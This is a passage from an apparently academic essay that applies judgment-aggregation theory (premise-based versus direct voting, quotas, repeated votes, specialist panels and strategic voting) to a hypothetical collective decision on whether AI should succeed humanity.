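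Real voters don't copy a single source, but a weak tendency to make the same mistakes has a similar effect. Survey statisticians use a standard formula to find how many independent answers a set of correlated ones is equivalent to. By that formula, if the correlation between any two voters' errors is 0.01, a million voters provide about as much information as 100 independent ones. An exact calculation isn't feasible because, as Alabert and Farré explain, it needs the joint probability of every combination of votes. A practical substitute is to recalculate with the same percentages but only 100 or 1,000 voters. If the preferred result changes with the number of voters, the count doesn't determine which vote to follow.

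### Rules that take account of the majorities

A group could adopt a rule that takes into account how large a majority supports each premise, instead of choosing between the two results afterwards. Bovens and Rabinowicz (2004), in *Voting procedures for complex collective decisions*, consider a "sophisticated" premise-based procedure of this kind. The Bayesian rule from the previous section, which approves succession if it is more likely than not to be right, is one such rule.

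With even priors and competence above 50%, this rule differs from the ordinary premise-based procedure only by overturning approvals that rest on narrow margins. By a rough calculation, with 101 voters at 55% competence, it would be right about 91% of the time, against 90% for the ordinary procedure. The improvement is small because all the premises pass only an eighth of the time, and when they do, the margins are often wide enough to justify approval. The rule's drawback is that somebody has to choose the priors and the competence level, and voters may suspect that person of picking values to get the outcome they want.

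Alabert and Farré offer a simpler rule that needs only the ballots. Under their *path-based* rule for two premises, the conclusion passes if the voters who accept both premises outnumber those who reject the first and also those who reject the second. The rule is meant to ensure that supporters of the conclusion can defeat the opponents of each premise without help from people who reject the conclusion. In the earlier example of seven voters, three accept both premises, two reject the first and two reject the second, so succession passes.

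The path-based rule falls between the two basic procedures. It approves whenever the direct vote does, and only when the premise-based procedure does. With three or five voters, it always gives the same result as the direct vote. Apart from ties, it is also equivalent to the merging method from the previous section, because the supporters of the conclusion outnumber the opponents of a premise exactly when the share accepting the conclusion and the share accepting that premise add up to more than 100%.

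A different line of work leads to the same condition. In *A general method for deciding about logically constrained issues*, Camps, Mora and Saumell (2010) revise the support for each proposition before deciding. If several propositions together imply another, they give the implied proposition at least as much support as the least supported of them. In the opening example, the three premises imply succession and each has 67% support, so the revised support for succession rises from 0% to 67%. The rejection of succession still has 100%, so the group rejects succession. Any two premises, together with the rejection of succession, imply that the third is false, so the revised support is 67% both for and against each premise, and the premises become undecided.

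Camps and colleagues also let a group require a minimum margin between the support for a proposition and the support for its negation, and leave the proposition undecided if neither side reaches that margin. Under the standard rule, with a required margin of 20 percentage points, the share accepting the least popular premise and the share accepting succession would have to add up to more than 120%. Three methods designed for different reasons agree on the condition, which is some reason to regard it as a natural compromise. But it still has the merging method's weakness of rarely approving succession when voters are only moderately competent.

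Alabert and Farré compare how often their rule and the two basic procedures produce false yeses and false noes. They measure false yeses when exactly one premise is true, which is the most dangerous situation, and false noes when both are true. These are their results for 11 voters with 60% competence.

| Rule | False yes when one premise is true | False no when both are true |
|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | 19% | 43% |
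| Path-based | 5% | 74% |
| Conclusion-based | 3% | 83% |

No rule in the table is best at avoiding both false yeses and false noes, so the choice depends on how much worse one mistake is than the other. If a false yes is no worse than a false no, Alabert and Farré prove that the premise-based procedure is the best of the three for any odd number of voters and any competence above 50%. The premise-based procedure approves some combinations of ballots that a stricter rule rejects. Their proof shows that each of these combinations is more likely when both premises are true than when only one is, so accepting them adds more correct approvals than false ones.

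If a false yes counts for more than a false no, any of the three rules can be best. The next table converts Alabert and Farré's weights for 11 voters into the ratio of the weight on a false yes to the weight on a false no.

| Competence | Premise-based best | Path-based best | Conclusion-based best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | Below 2.3 | 2.3 to 4.6 | Above 4.6 |
| 75% | Below 6.8 | 6.8 to 55 | Above 55 |
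| 90% | Below 23 | 23 to about 2,000 | Above about 2,000 |

Voting on the premises can be justified even when a false yes is much worse than a false no, if the voters are competent enough. Adding voters also helps, but less efficiently. A group that votes on the premises needs 65 voters with 60% competence to keep the false yes rate below 5%, but only nine with 75% competence.

Alabert and Farré use no priors, so the weight has to reflect both how likely each situation is and how bad each mistake would be. Someone who thinks succession is very unlikely to be right should give false yeses more weight for that reason alone. In *The doctrinal paradox*, an earlier version of the paper, Alabert and Farré (2018) called the paradox "solved" because a group can settle the weight before anyone votes and then apply the best rule. This moves the disagreement to the weight, but settling the weight first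 is still good advice because once the votes have diverged, each side has a motive to argue for whichever weight makes its own result win.

### When a false yes is worse than a false no

Bovens and Rabinowicz left open how their tenure example would change if one mistake were worse than the other, but the effect is easy to calculate once we have a probability that succession should happen. If a false yes is *R* times as bad as a false no, approving succession has the lower expected harm only if that probability is more than *R*/(*R* + 1). This threshold is 50% if the two mistakes are equally bad and 99% if a false yes is 99 times as bad.

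The table shows the smallest equal margins that would justify approval by 101 voters at even priors.

| How many times as bad a false yes is | Probability needed | Margin at 55% competence | Margin at 60% competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 7 | 5 |
| 9 | 90% | 17 | 9 |
| 99 | 99% | 29 | 15 |
| 999 | 99.9% | 41 | 21 |

At 55% competence, a ratio of 99 requires a vote of 65 to 36 on every premise. Multiplying the ratio by ten adds only about 12 votes to each margin. Even if all three premises were true, 101 people with 55% competence would reach 65 votes on every premise only about once in 20,000 attempts. A group of such voters that accepts the ratio of 99 has in effect decided against succession before the vote. At 60% competence, the required margin is 15, and when succession should happen, the group would reach it on all three premises about 40% of the time.

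The same reasoning helps an organiser who must choose between the two basic procedures in advance. Grofman advised voting on the conclusion if wrongly accepting it would be worse than wrongly rejecting it. This is too simple, for the same reason as his advice about likelihood. With 101 voters at 60% competence and even priors, the direct vote almost never approves succession, and 94% of the premise-based procedure's approvals are correct. The premise-based procedure therefore has the lower expected loss as long as wrongly approving succession is less than about 15 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it. At 55% competence, where only 60% of approvals are correct, the limit is 1.5 times.

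The main argument for a high ratio is that succession can't be undone. A group that wrongly keeps humanity going can vote again when it knows more about machine consciousness, but if it wrongly approves succession, no humans will be left to notice the mistake, and an AI that feels nothing will have no reason to correct it. The reply is that refusing a better future is also a loss. On Shiller's view, artificial beings could have far better lives than ours, and every generation of delay prevents some of those lives.

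To see what the disagreement depends on, suppose the human future contains one unit of wellbeing a year, a false yes lasts 1,000 years, and the group corrects a false no after ten years. The loss from a mistake is the difference in wellbeing between the future the group chose and the one it should have chosen.

| AI's future if succession is right | AI's future if succession is wrong | Cost of a false yes | Cost of a false no | Ratio |
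|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units a year | 0 | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 100 units a year | 0 | 1,000 | 990 | About 1 |
| 100 units a year | −100 units a year | 101,000 | 990 | About 102 |

In the first row, a successful AI future would be twice as good as the human one, and irreversibility alone produces a ratio of 100. In the second, the AI future would be a hundred times as good, so ten years of delay would be almost as bad as losing humanity for a thousand years. In the third, the AI could also suffer as greatly as it could flourish, which restores the high ratio. So anyone who argues for approving succession because the potential gain is enormous has to explain why the potential suffering isn't enormous too. The table adds up wellbeing, as totalism recommends, but someone who values humanity for its own sake would put more weight on losing it.

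The ten-year limit matters just as much, and it isn't guaranteed. A large electorate with competence below 79.4% would reject succession in every direct vote, so a false no would last as long as the electorate kept voting directly on the conclusion. In the first row, a false no that also lasted 1,000 years would lower the ratio from 100 to 1. People who justify caution by irreversibility should therefore want a way to find out that a no was wrong, which repeated direct votes don't provide.

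A high ratio still seems more defensible for a first vote. Nobody yet knows how to check whether an AI is conscious or suffering, mistakes about this would be the hardest to reverse, and a delay gives people time to learn. These reasons support a ratio well above 1, but not an infinite one. If a false yes were infinitely worse than a false no, no evidence could justify succession, and holding a vote would be pointless.

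### Raising the quota

An organiser who worries about false yeses might require more than a simple majority, and a natural choice is the lowest quota that stops the group from contradicting itself. Under the standard rule, the group contradicts itself if it accepts all three premises and also accepts that succession should not happen. Suppose it accepts each of these four propositions only if more than three-quarters of voters do. If it accepted all four, fewer than a quarter of voters would have rejected each one. Those who rejected at least one would then add up to less than the whole group, so at least one voter would have accepted all four. No voter who follows the standard rule can do that, so the group cannot contradict itself in this way.

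The quota must exceed three-quarters. If one of four voters accepts every premise and each of the others rejects a different one, all three premises get 75% of the vote, and so does the rejection of succession. The required quota also depends on the connection rule. If the group votes on the standard rule instead of assuming it, a contradiction involves five propositions, so by the same argument the quota must exceed four-fifths. Under the mixed rule, no contradiction needs more than three propositions besides the rule, so any quota above two-thirds is enough.

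Such a quota prevents contradictions, but the two procedures can still disagree. If 80% of voters accept each premise and 40% accept all three, the premises pass and imply succession. The 60% who reject succession fall short of the quota, so the group does not formally reject it and contradict its premises, but most members still oppose what the group is about to do. By the earlier calculation, every premise needs more than five-sixths support to guarantee a majority for succession.

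High quotas also block correct approvals. In a large group of independent voters, the share who accept a true premise is close to their competence, so a three-quarters quota passes true premises only if competence is above 75%. The direct vote, decided by simple majority, requires 79.4%, so a group that adopted the quota to make premise-based voting safer would lose most of that method's advantage over the direct vote.

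A lower quota has a better justification. With 101 independent voters at 55% competence, a ratio of 99 called for 65 votes, which is about 64% of the total and a margin of 29. A million independent voters would need the same 29-vote margin, so a 64% quota would be far stricter than necessary. But if shared mistakes make a national electorate only as informative as about 100 independent voters, 64% is roughly the right requirement. Shared mistakes are therefore a reason to set the requirement as a percentage instead of a number of votes. The organiser would also have to consider strategic voting, which a later section covers.

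### Requiring both votes to pass

Requiring succession to pass both the premise-based vote and the direct vote adds no safeguard under the standard rule with a simple majority in each vote. Every premise passes whenever succession wins the direct vote, so the outcome is always the same as under the conclusion-based procedure alone.

If some voters ignore the standard rule, or if the premises need a higher quota than succession does, succession can win the direct vote even though a premise fails. The premise vote then becomes a real check. Specialists could also vote on consciousness and flourishing while the public votes on succession. The two groups might make different mistakes, but the specialists would then have a veto.

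Under the mixed rule, requiring both votes to favor succession is stricter than requiring only one of them to. In the earlier examples, the premise-based procedure permitted succession when two of three voters opposed it, and forbade it when two of three supported it. Requiring both votes would forbid succession in both cases. That protects against more mistaken approvals, but in the second case it overrules a majority who agree that succession is permissible and disagree only about why.

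### Voting again

Holding both votes again will not remove the divergence if nobody has changed their mind, because in a large electorate it comes from the pattern of opinion, not from chance. A new vote is useful only if people have learned something or if different people take part.

Repeating the vote after every no is riskier. Suppose two premises are true and one is false, and 101 people with 60% competence vote on the premises. They wrongly approve succession about 2% of the time. If ten independent groups like this vote in turn, stopping at the first yes, the chance of a false yes is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. After 35 votes it is more than half. A false no is tolerable because people can vote again, but a yes is permanent, so a long enough series of votes will almost certainly end in succession even if it should never happen.

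The 18% assumes that the errors in each vote are independent. If the same people vote each time and keep their opinions, the chance over ten votes stays at 2%. For real votes held some years apart, the chance would fall between these figures, since many voters would be the same and would have read many of the same things.

The group could reduce the risk by making each vote harder to win. To keep the total risk over ten independent votes at 2%, each one could have only about a 0.2% chance of a false yes. The group could instead require two approvals in a row, which lowers the risk over ten votes to about 0.4%. When all three premises are true, the first two votes both approve succession 88% of the time, modestly less than the 94% for a single vote. But the second vote is a good check only if it doesn't repeat the errors of the first, so there is reason to leave several years between them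 or to ask different people.

Adding the counts from successive votes makes better use of the evidence than following the latest result. If a premise fails by 48 votes to 53 and then passes by 52 to 49 in a second, independent vote, the margins are −5 and +3. The total is −2, so the two votes together are evidence against the premise, although the more recent one was in favour. A group that acts on the latest result ignores what the earlier voters knew. If it keeps a running total, each new vote makes a false yes less likely, provided that the voters are better than chance and don't all make the same mistakes.

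## When voters judge some premises better than others

The accuracy results so far assumed that voters are equally competent on every premise, but real voters are unlikely to be. The premises of the standard rule concern machine minds, what makes a life go well, and the value of humanity, and someone could judge one of these well and another badly.

Unequal competence does little harm to a large premise-based vote if voters are right more than half the time about each premise. List lets competence differ between premises, and the majority on each still becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. The direct vote depends on the three competences multiplied together, so a voter who is weak on one premise has to be very good on the others to make up for it. If all three premises are true and voters are right 90% of the time about flourishing and extinction but only 60% about consciousness,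 succession gets 48.6% of the vote and loses.

### A shared mistake about consciousness

The premise-based procedure becomes dangerous when most voters are wrong about one premise. Suppose the AI would not be conscious, but 70% of a large electorate think it would. Suppose also that the AI would flourish if it were conscious and that human extinction would not be bad, and that voters judge each of these premises correctly 70% of the time. All three premises pass with about 70% of the vote, so the premise-based procedure approves succession by an AI that is not conscious. In a direct vote, if each voter's answers on the three premises are independent, only about 34% (0.7³) accept all three, so the group correctly rejects succession.

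The direct vote gives the right answer here only because voters make other mistakes. Many people who wrongly think the AI would be conscious also wrongly think it would not flourish or that extinction would be bad, so they vote no. Bovens and Rabinowicz call this reaching the truth by mistake.

The protection therefore disappears once voters are well enough informed about the other two premises. If their competence on each is *x*, support for succession is 0.7*x*², which exceeds one half when *x* is above about 84.5%. Both procedures then approve succession. The table gives the threshold for mistakes of other sizes.

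| Share who wrongly think the AI would be conscious | Competence on each other premise above which the direct vote also approves |
|---|---|
| 55% | 95% |
| 60% | 91% |
| 70% | 84.5% |
| 80% | 79% |
| 90% | 75% |
| 100% | 71% |

When the conclusion depends on one premise, such as the one about consciousness, and most voters wrongly accept it, the premise-based procedure reaches the wrong conclusion, while the direct vote often still reaches the right one. If another premise is also false and most voters know this, the mistake about consciousness does no harm, because both procedures reject succession anyway.

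Neither procedure helps when voters make the opposite mistake and reject a true premise. If the AI would be conscious and 70% of voters deny it, the first premise fails and so does succession. Succession also fails in the direct vote, with about 15% support. Under the mixed rule, the direct vote may not even block succession when a majority wrongly accepts a premise. Suppose the AI would not be conscious, 70% think it would, and extinction would be bad, as 70% correctly believe. The premises about consciousness and flourishing pass, so the premise-based procedure permits succession. In the direct vote, 30% permit succession because they think extinction would not be bad, and another 34% because they accept the other two premises, so succession passes with 64%.

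The masking can also lead to a wrong result under the standard rule. If the AI would be conscious and 70% of voters correctly think so, the ballots look the same as before. The direct vote still gets 34%, so the conclusion is rejected, this time wrongly. An organiser reading these ballots has to judge whether the public is good or bad at recognising consciousness. Suppose the public's competence is either 70% or 30%, the prior probability of consciousness is 50%, and nobody doubts the other two premises. The probability that the AI would be conscious then equals the probability that the public's competence is 70%.

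### Competence that depends on the answer

We have some reason to expect a mistake of this kind. In the 2024 survey by Dreksler and colleagues, most of the public thought an AI would need subjective experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. A majority of the AI researchers did not think experience was necessary for any of the abilities on the list. An AI able to replace humanity would presumably have all these abilities. If the researchers are right, it could have them without feeling anything, but much of the public would infer that it was conscious.

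Voters who reason this way are usually right about consciousness when the AI is conscious and usually wrong when it isn't. In such cases, Alabert and Farré suggest giving voters one competence for when a premise is true and another for when it is false. If 70% of people would say the AI is conscious whether or not it is, their competence is 70% when it is conscious and 30% when it isn't. Their vote then provides no evidence about consciousness, however large the majority.

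With a slightly more informative electorate, a large majority for a premise can be evidence against it. Suppose each voter has a 75% chance of saying yes if the AI would be conscious and a 65% chance if it would not. With 101 independent voters and an even prior, a vote of 68 to 33 in favour makes it only about 20% likely that the AI would be conscious, because the premise would get about 66 votes on average even if it were false. The vote is evidence for consciousness only if at least 71 people say yes. An organiser who knew these percentages could set a higher quota for this premise, but measuring them would require a set of AI systems already known to be conscious or not, which nobody has.

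### When one voter's answers are linked

In the example of the shared mistake, the direct vote rejected succession because voters' answers to the three premises were unrelated. Correlations between the answers can weaken or strengthen the direct vote's protection against the mistake, depending on what causes them.

Alabert and Farré describe a link between two premises using three numbers: a voter's competence on the first premise, their competence on the second if they were right about the first, and their competence on the second if they were wrong. Suppose everyone agrees that extinction would not be bad, so only consciousness and flourishing are in dispute. As before, 70% wrongly think the AI would be conscious, and 70% correctly think it would flourish if it were. The table compares unrelated answers with two kinds of link.

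| | Right about flourishing, if right about consciousness | Right about flourishing, if wrong about consciousness | Support for succession |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated answers | 70% | 70% | 49% |
| Some voters understand AI better | 90% | 61% | 43% |
| Some voters are keener on AI | 35% | 85% | 59.5% |

In the second row, people who are right about one premise tend to be right about the other. Fewer people are then wrong about consciousness but right about flourishing, so succession loses by more. In the third row, people who admire AI tend to say yes to both questions. More people then accept both premises, and the direct vote approves succession, as the premise-based procedure does.

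The same thing can happen with three premises. Suppose part of the electorate answers as a bloc, with 70% accepting all three premises and 30% rejecting them all, while the rest answer each question independently. The direct vote approves succession once the bloc contains more than about 44% of voters. The earlier calculation for three true premises gave the same figure because the ballots are the same. A link between voters' answers can therefore lead the direct vote to approve succession whether or not it should happen.

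In List's limiting case, each voter is either right about all the premises or wrong about all of them. The larger group decides the vote under both procedures, so the procedures always agree. But this case requires voters to be as likely to be right about one premise as about any other, so it can't describe an electorate that is usually right about extinction and usually wrong about consciousness.

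### Leaving a question blank

Someone may have a firm view on human extinction and no idea whether a machine could be conscious. On a ballot with separate questions, they can answer one and leave the other blank. If the ballot asks only about the conclusion, they have to combine the two into a single answer.

Under the standard rule, this counts against succession. A voter who is unsure about consciousness can still vote no if they reject another premise, because one false premise is enough, but they can't vote yes even if they accept the other two. Suppose 40% of people have no view on consciousness, 70% of those with a view on any given premise accept it, and answers to different premises are independent. If people who can't reach a conclusion abstain, support for succession falls from 34% to about 26% of the votes cast. If people vote on each premise separately, the consciousness premise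 still gets 70% of the votes cast.

Blank answers make the result more accurate if the people who leave them would otherwise have guessed. Suppose that, of 101 voters, 41 each have a 60% chance of judging consciousness correctly and the other 60 are guessing. If everyone answers, the majority is right about 79% of the time. If the guessers abstain, this rises to about 90%. But the better judges could be the ones who abstain, because people who have studied consciousness may be the most aware of how hard the question is. If only the guessers answer, the result is no better than chance.

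Terzopoulou and Endriss, in *Optimal Truth-Tracking Rules for the Aggregation of Incomplete Judgments*, work out how to count incomplete ballots. In their example, a hiring committee has one day to assess two papers by a candidate, who gets the job only if both are excellent. One professor spends the whole day on the first paper, and two others read both. The professor who read only the first paper thinks it is excellent, and the other two disagree. The committee has to decide whether one careful reading should outweigh two hurried ones.

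The model has two premises, each as likely to be true as false. People who judge only one premise are right about it with probability *q*. People who judge both are right about each with a lower probability *p*, which is still above one half. The most accurate rule is to take a weighted majority vote on each premise and derive the conclusion from the results. Someone who judged one premise gets a weight of log(*q*/(1 − *q*)), and someone who judged both gets log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). If *p* is 60%, one person who judged a single premise outweighs two who judged both when *q* is above about 69%.

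The weights would be hard to use in a vote on succession, because someone would have to estimate them. They could also be negative for voters who are usually wrong, so that a yes would count as evidence for no, and few electorates would accept that. Terzopoulou and Endriss identify another problem, which arises when voters choose which premises to judge. A voter with views on both can leave one blank to get a specialist's greater weight on the other. Voters who want their own opinion to win might do this, though those who want the group to find the truth have no reason to. The problem disappears if the organiser decides which premises each voter judges.

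### Giving the consciousness question to specialists

Dividing the questions among voters can also make the group more accurate. Terzopoulou and Endriss calculated the best division for groups of five to 15 people at several levels of accuracy. In every case they tried, at most three people should judge both premises, and the rest should judge only one.

*Group knowledge and group rationality* calls a procedure of this kind the *distributed premise-based procedure*. Each premise goes to a different subgroup, which decides it by majority, and the connection rule then gives the conclusion. Specialising may make people more accurate, but a smaller group's majority cancels out fewer individual errors. With three premises and 51 people, each subgroup has 17 members. If each person would be right about a premise 60% of the time when judging all three, the division is worthwhile if specialising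 raises this accuracy above 66.8%. The threshold is only 53.4% if accuracy starts at 52%, but almost 88% if it starts at 75%.

An organiser might let everyone vote on flourishing and extinction but give the consciousness question to a panel of specialists. Suppose the public makes the 70% mistake described above, and the panel has 101 independent members who are each right 65% of the time, whether or not the AI would be conscious. The panel's majority is then right about 99.9% of the time. The group will therefore almost certainly reject succession if the AI would not be conscious, and almost certainly approve it if the AI would be conscious and the other two premises pass. The direct vote would have rejected it in both cases.

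The assumption that specialists judge independently is hard to defend. Dreksler and colleagues note that experts disagree about how to define and detect subjective experience, as well as about whether AI will have it. Two specialists who accept the same theory of consciousness would probably give the same answer about the same machine. Suppose the panel has three schools of equal size, each school votes as a bloc, and each school's theory has an independent 65% chance of giving the right answer. The panel is right only about 72% of the time. If one school holds a majority of the seats, whoever chooses the panel may effectively choose its answer, and the panel is right 65% of the time, no better than a single specialist.

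The survey gives little sign that working on AI leads to agreement. When asked how likely it was that AI with subjective experience would exist by 2100, AI researchers gave estimates with a standard deviation of 34 percentage points, against 36 for the public. They were also no more confident in their forecasts than the public was. In both groups, the median estimate of the chance that we could tell if an AI had subjective experience was 60%. These researchers study AI, not consciousness, so a panel with neuroscientists and philosophers might do better. But the panel's most credible contribution may be just to tell voters that impressive behaviour doesn't prove an AI is conscious, even if it can't tell them whether the AI is conscious.

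The choice of specialists can change the group's decision even without schools. In the opening example, each of the three voters rejects a different premise. There are six ways to give each voter one premise to decide alone. The group approves succession in the two where nobody gets the premise they reject, and rejects it in the other four.

A panel also needs the authority to decide. Estlund's *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority* accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but denies that this alone gives them authority. It compares them to a doctor, who knows more than the patient but whose right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent. By the same reasoning, the public would have to agree to the panel before it met, presumably by voting on its membership and powers.

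The connection rule determines how much power the public would hand over. Under the standard rule, a panel that decides only on consciousness can block succession but can't bring it about, because the public still has to accept the other premises. Under the mixed rule, a panel that decides on both consciousness and flourishing could permit succession even if every member of the public thought human extinction would be bad.

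### Whether the badness of extinction has a correct answer

An organiser might want to give the extinction question to specialists too, perhaps moral philosophers. That makes sense only if some answers are better than others. Bovens and Rabinowicz accept that in some contexts no independent truth exists, and the right decision is whatever a legitimate procedure produces. They think this is often the wrong way to see a vote, because the losers may accept that a decision was legitimate but still think it was mistaken, and argue that it was bad for the group, not just for themselves. People would surely argue about extinction in this way. That would show that they treat the question as having a right answer, but they could be wrong about that.

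If the question of whether human extinction would be bad has a correct answer, the results on accuracy apply as they stand, and how well the procedures do depends on how well people judge that question. The surveys found that about two-thirds of people think extinction would be bad. If they are right, the public's competence is about 67%, and both procedures correctly reject succession under the standard rule. If they are wrong, its competence is about 33%, and both procedures reject succession whether or not the AI would be conscious and flourish. The survey results are the same in both cases. If attachment to our own species is a bias, as Shiller thinks, a larger electorate wouldn't cancel it out, since every voter is human.

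Even if the extinction question has no correct answer, voters can be wrong about whether the AI would be conscious and flourish. We can then ask what a majority would choose if everyone knew these facts. Suppose the AI would be conscious and would flourish, and 80% of people don't mind human extinction. With full knowledge, 80% would vote for succession. But if each person is only 70% likely to be right about each factual premise, only about 39% (0.8 × 0.7²) vote for succession directly, and it fails. It passes in a premise-based vote with many voters, because a majority accepts each premise.

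If the electorate is large and voters' competence on both factual premises is above 50%, the premise-based procedure almost always gives the result that an informed majority would choose. When the facts favour succession and 80% of voters don't mind extinction, the direct vote gives that result only if competence is above 79%. If only 60% don't mind extinction, the threshold rises to 91%. The case for voting on the premises therefore doesn't depend on there being a moral truth about extinction, though voters must still be better than chance on the facts. The shared mistake about consciousness would also be just as dangerous.

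If a question has a right answer and voters are competent, a large majority is evidence that the minority is wrong. The majority's size is not evidence of error when the question is a matter of preference, so the argument for letting 51% settle the extinction question then has to rest on fairness. A minority that would lose its descendants and its culture could reasonably ask for a higher quota.

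A third possibility is that an answer is correct if it fits what the voters would value after careful thought. Bovens and Rabinowicz trace a similar idea to Rousseau, who wanted voters to give their view of the general will instead of their personal preferences. If the group shares these values, each voter is judging the same thing and can be mistaken about it, so the jury theorem applies again. People may know their own values better than they know machine minds, which is a reason to expect competence above 50%, though few have had reason to work out what they think about a peaceful end to humanity.

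If considered values differ from person to person, two people can give opposite answers about extinction and both be right. A group can still aim for the result that most people's considered values, together with the facts, would support. Suppose that after careful thought 60% of people would find extinction acceptable and 40% would find it bad. If 80% of each group recognise which view they would reach, the premise that extinction is acceptable passes with 56% of the vote. Even if both factual premises were true, the direct vote would then approve succession only if voters were more than about 94% likely to judge each of them correctly.

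The premise-based procedure can also misreport voters' considered values if one group finds its own values harder to recognise than the other group does. Since most people picture extinction as a catastrophe, those who would accept a gradual and voluntary end may not realise it when they first see the question. Suppose 60% of voters would accept the premise on reflection. If only 70% of them realise this when they vote, while 95% of the others recognise their own view, the premise gets 44% of the vote and fails. The organiser would have to describe clearly how humanity would end and give people time to think before they answer, because counting the votes differently can't fix this problem.

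## Strategic votes and slanted questions

The results so far assume that voters answer every question honestly. Under the premise-based procedure, some voters could get an outcome they prefer by lying. Voter 3 in the opening example thinks the AI would be conscious and would flourish, but opposes succession because human extinction would be bad. If all three voters are honest, the group approves succession, because the other two outvote Voter 3 on extinction. But Voter 3 can block succession by voting no on every question.

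| | The AI would be conscious | It would flourish | Human extinction would not be bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1, honest | No | Yes | Yes |
| Voter 2, honest | Yes | No | Yes |
| Voter 3, voting no on everything | No | No | No |
| Majority | No (1–2) | No (1–2) | Yes (2–1) |

A false no on either consciousness or flourishing would have been enough to block succession. But Voter 3 may not know how the others will vote, and three noes give the best chance of blocking it. Voters 1 and 2 also oppose succession, so they have the same incentive.

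Under the standard rule, only opponents can gain by lying. A supporter accepts all three premises, so an honest ballot already helps succession as much as possible. Under the mixed rule, supporters can gain too. In an earlier example, one voter would permit succession because the AI would be conscious and flourish, another because extinction would not be bad, and a third would forbid it. Every premise fails by two to one when all three vote honestly, but passes by two to one if both supporters vote yes on everything.

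In a large electorate, a small share of voters can change the result. Suppose again that 60% think the AI would be conscious, 65% think it would flourish and 55% think extinction would not be bad, and that these answers are unrelated. About 34% of voters accept the premise about extinction but oppose succession for another reason. If slightly more than 15% of them vote against that premise, it fails and succession is rejected.

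### When voters care only about the outcome

In *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2007), Dietrich and List distinguish the opportunity to manipulate a vote from the incentive to do so. The opportunity depends only on the procedure. A procedure offers none if the group's answer to each question depends only on the votes on that question, and if an extra yes never turns a yes into a no. The premise-based procedure fails this test because its answer on succession depends on votes on other questions. The direct vote passes but leaves the premises undecided. For a ballot with premises, a connection rule and a conclusion, they prove that only a dictatorship can meet four conditions: it accepts any possible set of ballots, it could answer each question either way, its answers are always complete and consistent, and it offers no opportunity for manipulation.

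Whether voters use the opportunity to lie depends on what they want. *Reason-oriented* voters want the group to answer each premise as they would, whatever the effect on the conclusion. They have no reason to lie under the premise-based procedure, because it decides each premise by a separate majority. A false answer on consciousness can only move the group's answer on that premise away from the voter's own.

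*Outcome-oriented* voters care only whether the group reaches their preferred conclusion. Dietrich and List show that, for these voters, the two procedures have equilibria with the same result. An equilibrium is a set of ballots in which no voter can get a result they prefer by changing only their own ballot. Under the premise-based procedure, opponents of succession can never do better than to vote no on every premise, and supporters can never do better than to vote yes on all of them. If everyone votes this way, each premise gets as many yes votes as succession would get in a direct vote. So all the premises pass if a majority wants succession, and all fail otherwise.

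Dietrich and List prove this for rules in which every premise is required or any one is enough. The same argument works for the mixed rule, because there too an extra yes on a premise never counts against succession. Other equilibria can also exist. If all three voters in the opening example voted yes on everything, that would be an equilibrium, because none of them could block succession alone. But voting this way could never help them and might hurt them, so it's hard to see why they would do it.

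When everyone votes strategically, the two procedures no longer diverge, and voting on the premises loses its main advantage. With 101 voters, 60% competence and even priors, the premise-based procedure is right 98% of the time if voters are honest, but only 87.5% of the time, the same as the direct vote, if each voter answers all three questions with their view on succession. The published results also become misleading. In the opening example, all three premises would fail three to nothing, and anyone reading the count would think the group was certain that the AI would not be conscious, although two of its three members thought it would be.

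Voters may also want the group to accept a premise they think is false, or to reject one they think is true. Dietrich and List imagine an oil company owner who believes that carbon dioxide emissions warm the planet but doesn't want the group to say so, because taxes would rise. Similarly, someone who runs an AI company might think its systems would be conscious but prefer a public finding that they wouldn't be, because recognizing them as conscious could lead to laws protecting them.

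### When voters share a goal but not their evidence

Outcome-oriented voters treat their own opinion on succession as fixed. A person who wants the group to be right might be willing to change theirs, because other people's votes are evidence too. *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation* (de Clippel and Eliaz, 2013) starts from this idea. Its voters agree on the connection rule and on how bad each kind of mistake would be, but each has separate, imperfect evidence about the premises. They vote in whatever way makes the group most likely to avoid the worse mistakes, even if this means voting against their own evidence.

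Voting against one's own evidence can make sense because a vote matters only when it decides the result. Suppose 101 people with 60% competence and even priors vote directly on succession, and 100 of them vote yes only if their evidence supports all three premises. The last vote matters only if the other 100 split evenly. About 22 of the 100 should vote yes if all three premises are true, and about 14 or fewer if any premise is false. Fifty yes votes would be very unlikely in either case, but much less unlikely if all three premises are true. In this model, the odds that succession is right would then be more than a million to one, so the last voter should vote yes whatever their own evidence suggests. But if everyone reasoned this way, everyone would vote yes and the votes would contain no information. Neither voting on one's own evidence nor always voting yes is therefore an equilibrium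 of well-informed voting.

A compromise works much better in a large group. Suppose each person whose evidence supports at least two of the three premises rolls a die and votes yes unless it lands on six, while everyone else votes no. With 60% competence, succession gets an average of 54% of the vote if all three premises are true, 46% if one is false, and less if more are false, so a large direct vote would almost always be right.

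The general proof of de Clippel and Eliaz has the same structure. They look for probabilities of voting yes, one for each possible pattern of evidence, that put expected support above the quota whenever the conclusion is true and below it whenever the conclusion is false. Such probabilities exist for almost every way in which the evidence might depend on the facts. Voting with these probabilities need not be an equilibrium, but McLennan showed in 1998 that the best strategy for a group with a shared goal always is one, because if a voter could improve the result by departing from it, it would not be the best. So some equilibrium is at least as accurate as the strategy they found, and its chance of error shrinks towards zero as the group grows.

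The premise vote can do at least as well as the direct vote in a group of any size. Suppose that, in any equilibrium of the direct vote, the people who vote yes would accept every premise and the people who vote no would reject every premise. Every premise then gets the same number of votes, and the outcome matches that of the direct vote. Nobody gains by switching to a mixed ballot such as yes, no, yes. Since each of the other voters gives the same answer on every premise, a single voter is decisive on all the premises or on none. When the voter is decisive, a mixed ballot blocks succession, just as a plain no would, and the voter could not gain by switching to no in the direct vote because it was in equilibrium. Outcome-oriented voters cast these same ballots, but here the ballots only show that the premise vote can match the direct vote, and the group may have better equilibria.

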